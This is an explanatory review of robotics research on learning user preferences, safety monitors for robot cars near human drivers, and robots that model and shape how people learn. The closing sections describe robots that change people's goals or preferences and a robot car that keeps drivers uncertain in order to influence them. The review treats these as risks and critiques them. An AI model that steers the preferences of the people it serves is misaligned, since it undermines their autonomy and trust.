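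The reinforcement learning raised the AI critic's score for the explanations by 45 percent and the match between explanation and action by 37 percent. The training rewarded both directly, so the gains show that it worked as designed but are not evidence that passengers would prefer the result. A large team developed *Alpamayo-R1*, so we can't infer from its design whether Tian has changed his mind about representation alignment.

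### Have others confirmed it or found a way around it?

No other group seems to have published a test of RAPL on a real robot. Several have tried other ways to reduce the amount of human feedback needed, and their results are relevant to whether the encoder needs the rankings.

The strongest challenge comes from the video-model method of Luu and colleagues, which leaves its encoder unchanged and spreads a few human labels to thousands of unlabelled clips. They tested it on a real Sawyer arm, using 5 human labels for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the banana and 7 of 10 with the drawer. With a reward model trained only on the human labels, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. With behaviour cloning, it succeeded in 2 of 10 with the banana and 4 of 10 with the drawer.

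This is less feedback than Tian used, and the encoder was unaligned. But the labels concerned task completion rather than how the task was done, and ten attempts per task is even fewer than Tian's fifteen.

Luu and colleagues also tested one of Tian's main worries, that a general-purpose encoder will respond to irrelevant parts of the scene. In two simulated tasks, they changed the lighting and textures or played moving videos in the background. Average success was 78 percent without these distractions and between 74 and 82 percent with them. Modern video encoders may therefore handle distractions better than the image encoders that Tian tested. These results don't show whether they give enough weight to small details, such as the position of a grip.

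In later work on progress-guided preferences, Luu and colleagues from the same group use almost exactly Tian's hardware procedure, but without the 20 human rankings. They film a diffusion policy's attempts, score them against a few expert demonstrations, turn the scores into synthetic rankings and retrain the policy on those. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on simulated tasks.

Luu and colleagues used an unmodified R3M encoder, which did worst of all in Tian's hardware tests. The results may differ because they reward progress through the steps of a demonstration, and R3M may be good enough for that. A robot trained this way can learn to hold a bag by its edges only if the demonstrations show that grip and the encoder captures it.

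*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses differences in preferences between users, which Tian's hardware test left out. Its experiments include 30 users with different sampled preferences.

According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), an earlier method called RL-VLM-F showed that a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can replace the human who compares images if it is given a written description of the task. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues trained a model specifically to give this kind of feedback on robot videos. They compared it with several general-purpose encoders and reward models, including R3M, but not with RAPL.

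RL-VLM-F uses single images, which seriously limits its ability to capture preferences about how a robot does something. A fork lying in a bowl looks the same whether the robot placed it gently or dropped it. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model that compares whole videos. Its accuracy was 27 percent higher than RL-VLM-F's on pairs of videos that differed in quality, and 32 percent higher on pairs that showed different tasks. Neither test involved personal taste.

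Tian's case for RAPL is strongest when a preference is hard to put into words, but each of the three preferences he tested on real robots fits into a short sentence. A vision-language model given "hold the bag by its edges" could produce all 200 synthetic rankings without any rankings from the user. Tian's 2026 comparison suggests such models would still make many mistakes. But RAPL's synthetic rankings also contain mistakes, and Tian and colleagues don't report how many. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same videos.

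## How should a robot act when people are still learning or behave unexpectedly?

In his earlier Berkeley papers, Tian argues that a robot should become more cautious when a person stops behaving as predicted, and that it should plan for how its own actions change what the person learns. RAPL, by contrast, treats the user's preferences as fixed.

### The backward reachable tube

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied a robot car merging into a roundabout as a human driver approaches. A planner drives the car, and a separate safety monitor takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision.

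To do this, the monitor needs a backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding a collision within a given time (here, two seconds). The usual way to compute it is to imagine a game in which the robot tries to keep the cars apart and the human driver tries to crash them. Let V(x) be the smallest safety margin that the robot can guarantee from state *x*. At each instant, the two players push V in opposite directions:

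max over u_R, min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_H, u_R)

Here u_R and u_H are the controls of the robot and the human, and *f* describes how the state changes. The tube contains every state where V(x) is zero or less.

The size of the tube depends on what the human might do. In an invented example, a robot car is driving ahead of a human driver at the same speed and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the human can accelerate at up to 5 m/s², they can close ½ × (5 − 2) × 2² = 6 metres in two seconds, so every gap below 6 metres is in the tube. If the monitor could rule out human accelerations above 3 m/s², the unsafe gap would shrink to 2 metres.

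Drivers rarely try to crash, so a robot car that guards against everything they could physically do will brake for people who are letting it in, and may abandon the merge. Tian and his co-authors still treat the encounter as a game, but they allow the human only the moves that are plausible under a model of human driving.

### Leaders, followers and trust in the model

Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other responds. A driver in the follower role plans around the robot's path, perhaps by slowing down to let it merge. A driver in the leader role chooses a path expecting the robot to make room. Drivers in both roles want to travel at a good speed, drive smoothly, stay in their lane and avoid a crash. The researchers learned the weights on these aims from recorded driving.

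People don't always choose the best path, so the model gives each path a probability that grows with its reward R:

P(path) ∝ e^(β · R(path))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the driver picks the better path. When β is near zero, all paths are about equally likely. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had already used β to measure trust in a model of how people walk near a small drone. Tian and colleagues extended the idea to drivers who react to the robot. On this reading, a low β means only that the model explains the driver badly, and the driver may still be rational.

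Suppose a driver in the follower role gets a reward 1 higher for yielding than for speeding up, and the monitor initially assigns equal probability to each of the three values of β used in the paper. Suppose the driver then speeds up anyway.

| β | Predicted chance of yielding | Belief before | Belief after the driver speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
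| 20 | almost 1 | 0.33 | almost 0 |

One surprising action is enough to rule out the most confident version of the model. (The actual monitor also updates its belief about the driver's role, so it might conclude instead that the driver is leading.)

The monitor repeats the same loop throughout the drive:

1. It observes how both cars moved over the last two seconds.
2. It updates its beliefs about the driver's role and β.
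3. It predicts the driver's possible paths and discards those with a probability below 0.001.
4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and turning in the paths that remain, and treats these as the driver's limits.
5. It looks up the tube for those limits in a bank computed in advance.

If the human-driven car reaches the edge of the tube, the safety controller takes over. When β is low, almost every path is likely enough to keep, so the tube grows back towards its full size.

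### How well the monitor worked

The researchers compared this adaptive tube with the full one in simulation, using three kinds of driver. The rational driver played the Stackelberg game well, the noisy driver played it badly, and the distracted driver ignored it and held the controls constant. Each entry in the table is the number of time steps per run in which the safety controller overrode the planner, averaged over 20 runs.

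| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs had a collision. With a rational driver at the roundabout, overrides fell by about 80 percent. (The paper's text gives the reduction as about 20 percent, which must be a mistake, since 4.7 is about 20 percent *of* 23.3.) With the distracted driver, the monitor was nearly as cautious as the full tube, as it should be.

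The rational driver is a favourable test because the simulation and the monitor used the same kind of game. The distracted driver appeared in 40 runs across the two scenarios without a collision, but a true collision rate of up to about 7 percent could plausibly produce that result.

Removing parts of the method gave clearer evidence. When Tian and his co-authors took out β and relied on the game completely, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of roundabout runs. When they kept β but replaced the game with a model of drivers who ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but overrides with the rational driver rose to 24.7, slightly more than with the full tube. The simpler model couldn't account for a driver slowing down for the robot, so the monitor's confidence in it stayed low.

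They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive tube was much smaller than the full one, and the recorded drivers entered it less often. The drivers still entered it sometimes, so people accept closer encounters than the monitor would allow. The monitor was less overcautious on real traffic, but this test can't show whether it prevents crashes, because nobody in the recordings was reacting to it.

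### Where the guarantee stops

The safety guarantee holds only if the driver's actions stay within the set the monitor has kept. In the invented example, suppose that set includes accelerations only up to 3 m/s², and the monitor allows a gap of 4 metres. The driver then accelerates at 5 m/s² and closes 6 metres in two seconds, whatever the robot does. Enlarging the tube in response is too late, because the robot is already inside the larger tube.

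In *Deception Game* (2023), Hu, Zhang, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including Tian's, computed safety as if the robot would learn nothing more about the person during the period the calculation covers. They also list Tian's method as lacking a *recursive* guarantee, under which a robot that is safe now will still have a safe move at every later step. Their method adds the robot's beliefs to the state, so the imaginary opponent can mislead the robot about the opponent's intentions and exploit the mistake later.

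In 1,000 simulated road crossings, their controller never failed as long as the person did only things the robot still considered possible. It took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for a controller that guarded against everything. When the person did something the robot had ruled out, their controller failed in 3.3 percent of trials, while the fully cautious one still never failed.

In a larger version that Hu and colleagues could solve only approximately, the new controller failed 36 percent of the time against an adversary that broke the condition. The fully cautious controller failed 8 percent of the time but didn't finish the crossing in 84 percent of trials. So they fixed the problem of changing beliefs but still assumed that the person wouldn't do what the robot had ruled out.

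The later paper *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) learns a safety margin for each situation from past data, using a statistical method that limits the average risk. Its guarantee differs in kind from a tube's and depends on new people behaving like those in the data.

### A person's learning as part of the state

The driver in the safety paper may lead, follow or surprise the robot, but doesn't learn from it. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) consider someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm, who misjudges how it responds at first and improves with practice. The researchers call the person's current understanding an internal model, written θ_H. It can represent the person's beliefs about how the arm moves, or their current goal or preferences.

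They treat θ_H as a state that changes over time, much like the position of the arm:

θ_H(t+1) = f_L(θ_H(0), everything the person has seen and done so far)

Psychologists have proposed several rules for *f_L*, such as Bayesian updating or small corrections after each error. Rather than choose one, Tian and his co-authors trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict how θ_H changes.

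Nobody can observe θ_H, so the network has to learn from people's actions. Suppose a person wants to move the arm 10 centimetres and believes it moves one centimetre per unit of command. They command 10 units, but the arm is sluggish and moves only 5 centimetres. If they then command 7 units for the remaining 5 centimetres, they seem to have revised their estimate to about 0.7 centimetres per unit. Training the transformer generalises this inference by searching for the learning rule that makes the recorded actions most probable, assuming people act nearly optimally given their current beliefs.

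In general this calculation is hopelessly slow, because each change in θ_H means solving a new planning problem to find out what the person would do. The researchers therefore used a linear-quadratic approximation, in which the arm's motion is linear and the person's reward is quadratic:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

reward = − xᵀQx − uᵀRu

Here *x* is the arm's distance from the goal and *u* is the command. A and B describe how the arm moves, Q penalises distance from the goal, and R penalises effort. θ_H consists of A and B if the person is learning how the arm moves, and of Q and R if their preferences are changing. For problems of this form, a standard equation gives the best command directly, and it is smooth enough to train the network through. However, this form limits the method to representing fairly simple beliefs and preferences.

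The robot then plans with a state that includes both the arm and θ_H. In the teaching experiments its reward was

− ‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* is the truth about the arm, u_H is the person's command and *u* is the command actually carried out, an equal mix of the person's and the robot's. The first term rewards the robot for correcting the person's beliefs, and the second for interfering as little as possible. With simulated learners, this robot corrected beliefs much faster than practice alone and nearly as fast as a robot that knew the true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once the person understood the arm.

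### Teaching by exaggeration

In the user study, 12 people provided data on how they learned to control a Jaco robot arm with hand gestures, and another 10 tested the robot's teaching. They had to guide the arm through four points in a diamond while software added a constant bias in one direction. Each of the 10 used one arm that taught and one that didn't, with a different bias for each.

The teaching robot exaggerated the bias at first, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were then closer to the best possible ones than when they practised alone (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But they rated their own performance (p = 0.689) and their understanding of the arm (p = 0.299) no better with the teaching robot. The researchers suggest that the sessions, about a minute each, were too short for people to feel a difference.

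People may have given better commands because the robot kept the arm in easier positions, rather than because they understood it better. The robot supplied half of every command throughout the teaching condition, and the paper reports no test with the teaching switched off. The claim that people learned *faster* is less well supported than the main result, since the difference between the two robots did not change significantly from the first half of the session to the second (p = 0.098). All the participants had technical backgrounds and were 34 or younger.

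### People also learn to resist

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied repeated encounters in which the robot's goal is to get people to give way. They cite both of Tian's papers and object that game-based models assume people always react in the same way.

In one of their studies, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside a robot car 30 times in each of two settings. A robot that used a Stackelberg game got people to slow down or yield at first, but they gradually learned to get around it. A robot that planned for this adaptation continued to influence people to the end. Tian's safety monitor should handle this change because it keeps re-estimating the driver's role. But if a driver stops yielding, many of the overrides that the monitor had avoided would probably return.

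In a second study, with a drone and 11 people, the robot kept its influence by being unpredictable. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) later measured the downside of this unpredictability in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, in which 30 people drove through 20 lane merges with each of three simulated robot cars.

| Robot car | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
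| Predictable and accommodating | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Always tries to keep drivers uncertain | 2 | 2 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the accommodating car. The switching car deterred this about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less of the drivers' trust, but they still clearly trusted it less than the accommodating car.

### When the robot changes what people want

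Correcting a false belief about a robot arm is fairly uncontroversial. In two other simulations, Tian and colleagues let the robot change the person's goal or preferences. In the first, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. In the second, the person wants to reach straight for a cup, but the robot has information showing that grasping from above works more often.

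The researchers rewarded the robot for doing the task well with little interference, not for changing anyone's mind. They assumed that "the robot knows best" which goal or motion leads to success. Changing the person's mind still emerged as a good strategy. The robot intervened strongly at the start, and the simulated person then agreed with it and needed less help. A robot that assumed people never change pushed back for a while and then carried out the person's commands.

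Both examples are benign because the robot is right. The mathematics would be the same if the robot were wrong about the trays, or if its designers had chosen a goal that suited them better than the user. Tian and his co-authors also warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as thinking only a step ahead, the transformer will distort its account of their learning to compensate, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways. The transformer also learns an average over all its participants, so it may be wrong about any particular person. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a similar risk in social robots, where a user model that puts too much weight on comfort, agreement or engagement can steer people.

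A better model of learning wouldn't settle whose preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Dragan, 2024) compares eight possible answers and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Tian's simulations fit the answer called "privileged reward", in which the designer picks one set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it. Someone has to justify that choice, and the system may still push people away from the chosen preferences. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that helps him pursue that ambition will lead him to abandon it.

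Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a system may influence someone only if every set of preferences the person could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In the tray example, whether the robot may nudge the person depends on how it represents the goal. If it has stored "the left tray", moving the object anywhere else counts as a loss, so the test forbids the nudge. If it has stored "a tray with room", the test allows the same nudge. Tian and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that the person's real goal may stay fixed while only the subgoal changes, and that robots will often fail to represent the difference.
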